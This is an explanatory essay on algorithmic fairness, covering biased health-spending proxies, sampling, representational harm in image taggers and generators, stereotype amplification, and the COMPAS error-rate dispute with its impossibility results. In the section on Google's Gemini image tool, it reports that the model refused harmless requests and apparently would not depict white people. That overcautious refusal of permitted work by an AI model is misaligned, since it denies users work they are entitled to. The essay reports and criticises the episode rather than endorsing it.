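Researchers have since turned the lesson into routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. It also mentions a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are not relevant to strokes but are more common in the records of people who use a lot of healthcare, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. *Detecting, Characterizing,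 and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) introduces AEquity, a method for detecting a distorted proxy from a small sample. When its developers tested it on the health-spending case, 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of the data, were enough to identify the least distorted of three outcomes.

Important decisions are still based on spending, though. The US government pays insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of its public insurance programme for older people, according to how much it expects their members to cost. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that these payments rest on spending patterns that partly reflect underdiagnosis and poor access to care. Researchers used claims from 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries to test two remedies. One builds "fair spending" targets for racial and ethnic groups into the payment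 formula, and the other adjusts the payments afterward. Both still predict spending but correct for its distortions, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues changed the outcome being predicted.

Runquist (2026) writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that the US government is narrowing its requirements in this area. That leaves more of the checking to the hospitals that buy these systems. Runquist urges hospital leaders to audit tools before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. Runquist also says the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

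### Matching the population is not enough

Optum's developer had millions of records and still used the wrong outcome. Other systems go wrong because of which people their records cover. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger imagine a model of consumer preferences trained on women whose behaviour differs from that of women in general. Using this sample is an error, and it also produces an inequality because the model works less well for women than for men.

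According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, training data can be fairly representative in two different senses: they can match the population, or they can contain enough members of each group to be equally reliable for all. Matching the population is an obvious remedy for sampling errors, but it may not achieve equal reliability.

In a hypothetical country, 95 per cent of people belong to group A and 5 per cent to group B, and 20 per cent of each group has some illness. A researcher who doesn't know the illness rate estimates it for each group from a random sample. The typical error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the group's true rate and *n* is the number of people sampled from the group.

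| Sample | People from A | People from B | Typical error for A | Typical error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, matching the population | 950 | 50 | 1.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 10,000, matching the population | 9,500 | 500 | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000, half from each group | 500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The first sample matches the country's population exactly, but its estimate for B is more than four times as unreliable as its estimate for A. A sample ten times larger improves both estimates and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Only the third sample is equally reliable for both groups, but it doesn't match the population, so it gives the wrong national rate when the groups differ. If 40 per cent of B were ill, the true national rate would be 21 per cent, but the half-and-half sample would give about 30. The researcher can correct the national rate and keep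 the equal reliability by weighting each group's result by its share of the population.

Equal numbers from each group don't guarantee equal reliability either. Suppose a blood test reading above 10 means illness for members of A, but only a reading above 14 does for members of B. The model is given the reading but not the group. Among 950 members of A and 50 of B, a fifth of each group has a reading between 10 and 14. A threshold of 10 wrongly flags 10 members of B, while a threshold of 14 misses 190 ill members of A. A model that minimises total errors will use 10, which makes it right about 99 per cent of people overall but wrong about a fifth of group B. Doubling the data won't help, and with equal numbers from each group, both thresholds would produce the same number of errors. The model needs as input either the group or some further fact about patients that explains why the reading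 means different things.

### Two assumptions about what lies behind the records

In the policing example we knew the true rates, but in practice we usually have only the records. A recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that the police record, so different combinations of the two could produce the same recorded rates of 10 and 5 per cent.

| Possible world | First group | Second group |
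|---|---|---|
| The groups are alike | 20% × 1/2 = 10% | 20% × 1/4 = 5% |
| The records are complete | 10% × 1 = 10% | 5% × 1 = 5% |
| The groups differ, and the records exaggerate it | 25% × 2/5 = 10% | 20% × 1/4 = 5% |

No analysis of the records alone can tell these worlds apart, because each group has two unknown quantities and only one observed number.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that proposals for fair algorithms usually rely on an unstated assumption about how recorded features relate to the traits one would like to base a decision on. They call these traits the "construct space", the recorded features the "observed space" and the resulting decisions the "decision space". A college might care about grit, for example, but have only a questionnaire score for it.

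One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which holds that the recorded difference between any two applicants is within some small margin of the true difference. The other is "we're all equal", which holds that the true traits have nearly the same distribution in every group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) uses simpler versions without the margins, so that the records are exactly right or the groups are exactly alike. The two assumptions can both be true only if the records show no difference between groups, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) observes.

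A fair system should treat people with similar records alike if the records are accurate, but should give groups similar overall results if the groups are really alike. Friedler and colleagues show that each method can go wrong under the other assumption. In the policing example, giving both groups a score of 7.5 per cent removes a false difference if the groups are alike, but if the records are complete, it overstates the second group's risk and understates the first's.

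This demand for honesty is useful, but both assumptions can be false. Friedler and colleagues note that distorted records can exaggerate a real difference, and the hospital data show that records can also understate one. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Spending on them was also higher, but by less than their illness warranted. They made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those whom the original system selected automatically. Selecting both groups at the same rate would have reduced the Black share of those selected to 11.9 per cent and made the error worse.

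Evidence from outside the records can often narrow the choice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study compared speeding tickets with actual speeding, which the researchers estimated from the movement of mobile phones. The outside evidence needs checking too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) reports that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and might seem an objective check on a doctor's judgement, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin.

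"We're all equal" can also mean that a college should treat the groups as equal even if they differ, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of local schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings together because the mathematics is the same, but each reading needs a different argument. The first needs evidence about measurement. The second is a moral claim that no measurement could refute, and it could apply even to accurate data about an unjust world.

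### When an error is also a moral fault

People generally agree that an inaccurate prediction is a defect, but whether it also wrongs the person it concerns is unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

One view is that people have a claim to be judged accurately, however anyone else fares. An example in the encyclopedia is a bank whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The model learns to give lower scores to anyone with that name, so the bank denies a loan to a new applicant named Jamila who would have repaid it. She seems to have a complaint even if the name has nothing to do with race and the pattern is a coincidence. But every predictive system misjudges some people, so if every mistake wronged someone, any bank that based its lending on predictions would wrong people.

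The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, by contrast, argue that an arbitrary rule is not morally concerning in itself, but can become so when it shuts people out of important opportunities across the board. Jamila can go to another bank if one makes the mistake, but if every lender trains on the same data, she can't borrow anywhere. Their view fits the thought that a bad film recommendation wrongs nobody. But it seems too lenient toward a single hospital that carelessly overlooks a seriously ill patient, since one such mistake can do grave harm.

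Others think the cause matters. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether a face-recognition tool's failures with women are less unfair if they come from an oversight than if they reflect unjust standards of beauty. Knowing that the failure was an oversight doesn't help the person the tool misjudged, but the cause can add to their complaint, because someone who relies on prejudiced references extends the effect of the earlier prejudice. The cause also helps to show who should put things right.

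Seth Lazar and Jake Stone also ask whether the error was avoidable. On their account, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. This allows for the fact that all systems make mistakes. The model in the health-spending case was fairly clearly unfair by this standard, because the developer could change the outcome it predicted using the data and methods it already had, and the new model was better at finding ill patients. Some white patients would lose their places, but to sicker people. The account is less helpful when improving a model for one group makes it much worse for another, because the verdict then depends on what counts as "unreasonably".

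Whether an error was avoidable also depends on what the people responsible could have known. A developer who checked only spending would have thought the system worked equally well for Black and white patients. But hospitals had the diagnoses and laboratory results that revealed the error, and since 2019 any developer who predicts spending to find sick patients has had good reason to ask for those records.

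## When a depiction of a group is false, demeaning or merely accurate

The health-spending system harmed sick patients by giving them too few places on a programme. Search engines, image generators and chatbots show and describe people, often without allocating anything of that kind. A group can have grounds to object to a picture or a sentence even if nobody loses a job, a loan or a hospital bed because of it.

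### Representational harm

This is usually called representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach, which contrasts it with allocational harm. A system causes allocational harm when it unfairly denies opportunities or resources to members of a group. It causes representational harm when its output affects how people understand and regard a group, and so the group's standing in society.

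Kate Crawford made a stronger claim in a lecture the same year. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), she argued that biases that cause representational harm are the root cause of all allocational harm. That seems too strong. The health-spending system went wrong mainly because its developer used bills to measure illness, which doesn't require a demeaning picture of anyone.

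Katzman and colleagues studied systems that attach descriptive tags to photographs, and they found four types of representational harm.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treats a social group as natural and fixed | Sorts every face into "man" or "woman" |
| Stereotyping | Spreads an over-general belief about a group | Tags female doctors as nurses |
| Demeaning | Suggests that a group deserves less respect | Tags a religious group's wedding clothes as a "costume" |
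| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or what matters to it | Doesn't tag people in hijabs as "person" |

Most of these examples are also errors, but a system can do the same harm with correct tags. Some systems tend to tag men with their professions and women with their looks. If a system tags a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", every tag is true, but someone who reads only the tags will not learn that these women were protesting an injustice.

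The remedies can also work against each other. Removing all tags for social groups avoids presenting the groups as fixed, natural categories, but it may erase them. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the system's intended use can help decide which remedy to choose. A social media company might drop a risky tag, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional mistake.

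In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) object that most definitions of representational harm list behaviour and leave out what happens in people's minds. On their account, the harm consists of changes in thought and feeling that may leave someone worse off. They imagine a system that labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves her loan. She suffers no allocational harm, but the label may wrongly lead her to think less of herself. They also asked ChatGPT for famous soccer stars, and its list began with Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar. The list contains nothing false, but a girl who plays soccer might conclude from a list of men that the sport isn't for her.

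Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate a system's behaviour from its effects. Speech act theory distinguishes the words "Can you pass the salt?" from the request the speaker makes with them, and the request from its result, which is that someone passes the salt. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, like the request, and the harm as their result, which is the strengthening of a harmful social hierarchy.

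On a more exact definition, a stereotype presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some characteristic as a mark of really belonging. "Gay men are not very masculine" is an example. Stereotypes can also be flattering, as when people call an ethnic group a model minority. The definition helps to separate stereotypes from statistics, because "70 per cent of architects are men" doesn't imply that a woman is less of an architect.

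The account is weaker on the harm. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output strengthens a hierarchy as soon as a system produces it, before it has changed anyone's beliefs, which makes the harm nearly a matter of definition. Chien and Danks's version is easier to test because psychologists already have questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and the like, but in their soccer example Chien and Danks identify possible harms without measuring any.

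Corvi and colleagues also consider outputs one at a time and leave patterns across many outputs for later work. Complaints about image generators are often only about such patterns. For example, people may object when a generator shows architects mostly as men, but they don't object to a single picture of a male architect.

### Ten pictures of an architect

Suppose that 70 per cent of a country's architects are men, and someone asks an image generator for ten pictures of an architect. How many should show men?

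One answer is seven, because that matches the real share. Another is five, because the pictures may influence who thinks of becoming an architect. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, describes this as a choice between reflecting the world accurately and improving it. She argues that a generator that always produces a man for the prompt "CEO" may entrench the stereotype, and that people who use the pictures in art and films will spread it further.

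Alternatively, the right number may depend on what the user evidently wants. Someone illustrating a report on the country's workforce needs about seven men. Someone designing a poster to recruit students of both sexes may want five. Someone illustrating a story about an all-female firm needs none. This seems the best of the three standards when the purpose is clear, but a user who types only "an architect" reveals little about the purpose, so the system's developer has to choose a default.

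One lopsided set of images is weak evidence that a system fails to match the real share of men and women. If the real share of men is 70 per cent and the system draws a man with probability 0.7 each time, only about 27 per cent of sets of ten will contain exactly seven men, and about 3 per cent will contain ten.

A tester also has to choose which real-world share to compare a depiction with. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compare pictures of scientists with US labour data, in which 48 per cent of scientists are women. But that figure combines fields as different as physics, where about 20 per cent are women, and psychology, where about 75 per cent are. If "scientist" makes people think of a physicist, 48 per cent may be the wrong benchmark.

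An equal split between men and women is easier to test for, but it can conflict with the facts. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether the 50 pictures for each profession depart from that split. A generator that drew men in 35 of its 50 pictures of architects would fail, even though that is exactly the real share of men in the profession.

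### How 70 per cent becomes 100

A system's estimate of the share of architects who are men can be accurate, and the system can still draw ten men when asked for ten architects. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to an architect being a man and 0.3 to a woman, and always picks the more likely option, it draws a man every time.

If 70 per cent of architects are men, always guessing "man" is the best way to guess each architect's sex, because it is right 70 per cent of the time. Guessing "man" at random 70 per cent of the time, and "woman" otherwise, is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. But always guessing "man" gives a less accurate picture of the profession, because it leaves out the women.

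There are also intermediate cases. Chatbots have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly they favour likely words. Suppose a chatbot is writing a story about an architect and has to choose between "he" and "she". At a temperature of 1, it writes "he" 70 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84 per cent.

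As the temperature approaches zero, the share of "he" approaches 100 per cent. Many image generators have a comparable setting, called guidance, which makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

Researchers call the result stereotype amplification, because it makes mostly male jobs look more male and mostly female jobs look more female than they are. The remedy is to draw cases in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. Sampling this way doesn't help if the training data had the wrong proportions.

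### The Gemini episode

Developers can also overcorrect. Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024 and stopped it from making pictures of people about three weeks later. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". According to Gizmodo (2024), Gemini had produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to depict white people.

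Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

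In effect, Google had imposed a symmetry standard, under which the mix of races should stay the same when the request changes. That is sensible when the request changes from dog walkers to football players, but it produces a falsehood when the request changes to German soldiers in 1943, because race strongly affected who served in that army. By showing a racially mixed Nazi army, the pictures arguably also erased what the regime did to people because of their race, much as the tags leave the injustice out of the suffragists' march.

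Gemini had applied a symmetry where it didn't belong, and its refusals were nearly the opposite fault. It apparently treated requests differently that it should have treated alike, as a chatbot does if it draws a Black teacher on request but not a white one. Raghavan writes that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should both get what they asked for.

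Xiang, writing that same winter, correctly expected attempts at more balanced pictures to be politically fraught. But the episode is not a good argument against every such attempt. Google attributed the false pictures to tuning that ignored context, and a generator that varied the dog walkers but not the soldiers would have avoided them.

### What more recent generators draw

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial image generators in the summer of 2025. Each received 75 requests for a person at work, none of which mentioned gender. Another AI model judged whether each of the 965 resulting pictures showed a man, and it agreed with a human checker on 96 per cent of a sample. (Contreras's company, Aymara, makes the test.)

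| Type of job | Men in US labour data | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Balanced | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Mostly female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Five of the 13 generators drew only men for the 25 mostly male jobs. A generator that matched the labour data would do that at most about once in 190 tries, so these results look like exaggeration, in the same way as showing a 70 per cent majority as 100 per cent.

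But amplification doesn't explain the other two rows. It should have made the mostly female jobs look even more female, and it doesn't account for a balanced job coming out 68 per cent male. Contreras writes that the generators drew too few men in mostly female jobs, but the averages in the table show too many. A general tendency to draw men, combined with some amplification, fits the numbers better.

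Gupta and Brown found a much stronger version of this tendency in four older versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of free image generators. Of 8,000 pictures covering 20 occupations, 76 per cent showed men. Even for jobs that women mostly do, 58 per cent of the pictures showed men. Women are 82 per cent of American social workers, but only 22 per cent of those drawn by one version. The stereotype is that social workers are women, so it can't explain this result. The versions didn't improve steadily, as the share of men was 77 per cent in the first two, 81 in the third and 70 in the fourth. Gupta and Brown used one guidance setting throughout, so their results don't show how much of the skew came from that setting.

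An image generator can do well by one standard and badly by another. Of the 13 generators in Contreras's study, Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to showing equal shares of men and women in each type of job, and it got the top fairness score. Compared with the labour data, however, it drew too few men in mostly male jobs (64 per cent) and too many in mostly female ones (37.5 per cent). Runway's Gen-4 amplified the gender split between jobs the most, drawing men in 96 per cent of its pictures of mostly male jobs and 4 per cent of its pictures of mostly female ones, although its overall share of men was close to half, at 47 per cent.

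The results on race are also poor. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96 per cent of the people looked white. Most of the world's people are not white, so this default fails both the standard of equal shares and, unless the reference population is a country that is almost entirely white, the standard of the real share. Google's model also produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men than women.

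In November 2026, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compared pictures with US census data, using prompts that mentioned a surname, a job or a place. The two best generators, Flux Schnell and Imagen-4 Fast, had an average distance of 0.31 from the census, so about 31 per cent of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race to match it. Imagen-4 Fast under-represented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5 per cent.

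To match the census on the surname prompts, a generator has to treat "Chen" as evidence that someone looks Asian. That is accurate on average, but it means drawing a person differently because of their name, and the system that scored Anna's CV below Adam's had the same flaw. The difference seems acceptable in a picture, because a picture has to give the person some appearance and a CV score doesn't.

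### True but demeaning

Some of the best-known complaints are about search engines. Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) describes how a search for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites. Katzman and colleagues note that a search for "white girls" did not. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that a search for her own name brought up an ad asking whether she had been arrested, although the company that placed it had no arrest record for her. She then searched for more than 2,000 names on two websites. On one of them, names typical of Black people were 25 per cent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest.

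Both systems may have been accurate about clicks. A search engine can correctly rank the sites that people click on, and an advertising system can correctly learn that "arrested?" attracts more clicks beside some names than others, an explanation Sweeney considered but did not establish. But accuracy about clicks doesn't make the results accurate about Black girls or the ads accurate about Latanya Sweeney, so part of the complaint is still about error.

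Suppose the company advertised arrest records only for people who had been arrested, and that more of these people were Black because police had arrested more Black people. Every ad would then be true, but many people would still object if a search for a Black colleague's name brought up an ad for his arrest record.

On Waters and Honenberger's account in *AI biases as asymmetries*, this is probably unfair treatment in which the resources are attention and representation. The account works well for search results because the top of the page has room for only a few links, and pornography there pushes out what Black girls might want to find or want others to see.

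Swapping the groups works less well as a test for insults. Google Photos once tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". Tagging white people the same way would have insulted more people without fixing the problem. The insults would still have been unequal because, as Katzman and colleagues point out, the comparison has long been used to dehumanise Black people in particular. The wrong seems to lie in what the tag conveys rather than in how evenly it is applied, so a test that only swaps the groups could miss it.

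Chien and Danks would look at the effects instead, and they don't think every negative association is wrong. Their example is a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. This may be a permissible description of the economy, and it could help a government see who needs better access to credit. Hiding the association might lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

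This example seems to differ from the arrest ads because the information is relevant to what the user asked. The user here is studying credit, while the arrest ads appear even to someone who only wants a colleague's phone number. The same true information about arrests may be appropriate when an employer is legally checking a job applicant's record. So the user's purpose matters here, as it did for the ten architects, although no purpose makes the gorilla tag acceptable.

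Waters and Honenberger recommend keeping an asymmetry that accurately reflects the world, but preventing it from unfairly affecting actions. A bank can do this by knowing a statistic without using it to decide on loans. This is harder for a search engine, because showing a result is itself an action.

### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), the philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if it is true and supported by the evidence. Her example is someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that he will tip badly. Basu thinks the diner has grounds for complaint even if statistics support the belief and he does tip badly. She reasons that people care about what others think of them as well as how others act, and that in a society shaped by racism, the evidence itself may favour racist beliefs. She concludes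 that beliefs must meet moral standards as well as standards of evidence.

The main reply is that belief should depend only on evidence. If the waiter's evidence supports the belief, a duty not to hold it would require him to be irrational. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner adds that beliefs like the waiter's usually fail ordinary standards of evidence. A group average supports a claim about probability, such as "he is somewhat more likely than others to tip badly", but not the claim "he will tip badly". On this view, the waiter's fault was jumping to a conclusion, or then giving the diner worse service.

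This reply handles the waiter well, but it doesn't settle the case in which he believes only the modest claim about probability. Basu's supporters can say that the diner may still resent being seen through his race, and her critics can reply that he may dislike it but nobody has wronged him. It helps here to distinguish harm from wrong, which researchers on algorithms often fail to do, according to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024). The diner could be wronged without being worse off, so evidence that he suffered no harm wouldn't show that he wasn't wronged.

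The critics' argument is weaker when applied to AI outputs than to beliefs. A waiter can't easily stop believing what his evidence supports, but he can keep it to himself. A chatbot's developer can likewise choose what the chatbot's answers include unprompted. If a user asks for help planning dinner with a new colleague and the chatbot adds a true statistic about how people of the colleague's race tip, the colleague can object to the remark without claiming that anyone should have believed something else.

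## Are unequal error rates unfair?

Any system that helps decide who goes to jail will make mistakes about people in every group. People can object that it makes too many, but much of the research on algorithmic fairness is about the objection that one group gets more mistakes, or worse ones, than another.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that the scores draw on 137 questions, none of them about race, and that the developer, Northpointe, keeps the exact calculations secret.

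The article contrasts two people from Florida. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, as high risk, but she was not charged with any new crimes, which made her a false positive. Vernon Prater, who is white, was a false negative. COMPAS rated him as low risk, but he later went to prison for eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

Two cases are weak evidence about a tool that scores thousands of people, so the reporters also compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anyone with a medium or high score (5 or more) as flagged, because supervision agencies take more interest in those scores, according to Northpointe's guide. "Reoffending" meant a new arrest within two years, so any skew in whom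 the police arrest affects all the figures below.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

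Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own table supports this, since 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended. Flores and colleagues found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its data, and that a consistent cut-off for screening dates lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. If the error rates stay as they were, Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, falls from 61 per cent to about 52. But the correction barely affects the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who didn't. The gap between Black and white defendants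 also doesn't depend on which scores ProPublica counted as high-risk. When it counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white ones to get a false high-risk rating.

So both sides had their main facts roughly right, and they disagreed about which facts matter.

### Four measures

Researchers have proposed many statistical measures of fairness. Four of them are enough to follow the dispute.

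| Measure | What must be the same for every group | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of the whole group that is flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who have the trait | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration within groups | Share of people at each risk score who have the trait, which must also match the score | roughly equal at each score | roughly equal at each score |
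| Equalized odds | False positive rate and false negative rate | 45% and 28% | 23% and 48% |

If a risk score is calibrated within groups, 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent have the predicted trait. COMPAS scores aren't percentages, so researchers test a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds that COMPAS approximately meets this requirement.

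Hardly anyone defends equal selection rates for predicting crime. If two groups reoffend at different rates, even a perfect predictor would flag them at different rates. Equal selection rates make more sense when nothing about the recipient should affect the decision. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger give the example of stimulus payments to every citizen during a recession.

That leaves Northpointe's kind of measure, predictive parity, and ProPublica's, equalized odds. Predictive parity compares what the flagged people in each group went on to do, while equalized odds compares how often the tool flagged people in each group who went on to do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both fit the principle of treating like cases alike. People can be alike in their scores or in their conduct, and the principle doesn't specify which similarity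 matters.

Two of the sources just mentioned mix up these measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait, when it should be a share of the people who lack it. With the wrong denominator, the rates for COMPAS would be 37 per cent for Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 per cent for white ones (349 of 854), and the disparity ProPublica complained about would not appear. Waters and Honenberger write in *AI biases as asymmetries* that COMPAS satisfied "sufficiency", the usual name for the family that includes predictive parity and calibration, because its overall accuracy was similar for both groups (64 per cent for Black defendants and 67 per cent for white ones). Elsewhere they correctly define sufficiency as equal predictive power of the scores. Overall accuracy is a different quantity, and two groups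 can match on predictive parity while differing widely on accuracy, as the next example shows.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows that a tool with predictive parity generally can't also satisfy equalized odds if the groups have different base rates.

Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people, so that *pN* of them have the trait. The tool misses a share of these equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR). Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who have the trait. Then for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who lack the trait gives the false positive rate:

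FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, and both groups have a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of these) | 300 | 120 |
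| All flags (correct flags are 80% of them) | 375 | 150 |
| False positives | 75 | 30 |
| Lack the trait | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 89% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of people who have the trait in each. But among people without the trait, it is four times as likely to flag those in the first group as those in the second.

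One could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 90 people in the second group, but that would help nobody in the first group, and only half the flags in the second group would then be correct. Lowering the first group's rate to 3.75 per cent without missing more people who have the trait would be an improvement, but it would require a better predictor, and flags would then be more reliable in the first group (94 per cent correct) than in the second (80 per cent).

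The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because then every term on the right can be the same for both groups. It also disappears if PPV is 100 per cent, which makes both false positive rates zero. Such a tool needn't be perfect. It could flag only people who are certain to have the trait and still miss, in each group, 40 per cent of all those who have it. (There is also a useless solution, a tool whose flags are all wrong.)

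For risk scores the result is stricter. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, combine calibration within groups with two conditions that extend equalized odds to scores. People who have the trait must get the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and people who lack it must get the same average score, *y*. The average score in a group with base rate *p* is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, and rearranging gives

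*y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if the bracket is zero, which makes *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. So everyone with the trait scores 1, everyone without it scores 0, and the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

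In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable if flags were to be equally reliable for both groups, but the gap could have been smaller. With the same PPV (63 per cent) and false negative rate (28 per cent) for both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, and COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders, so mathematical inevitability is only a partial defence.

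### Coins in two rooms

One can conclude from the conflict that every imperfect tool is unfair to somebody, or one can doubt that fairness requires satisfying all these measures. Hedden (2021) takes the second view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He looks for a prediction method that is obviously fair and checks which measures it violates.

In Hedden's example, people get coins at random and then go at random into one of two rooms, 20 to each. Each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The prediction method uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

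| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
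| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results don't apply, yet the method violates ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups. The error rates differ because room A has more lopsided coins, which are easier to predict.

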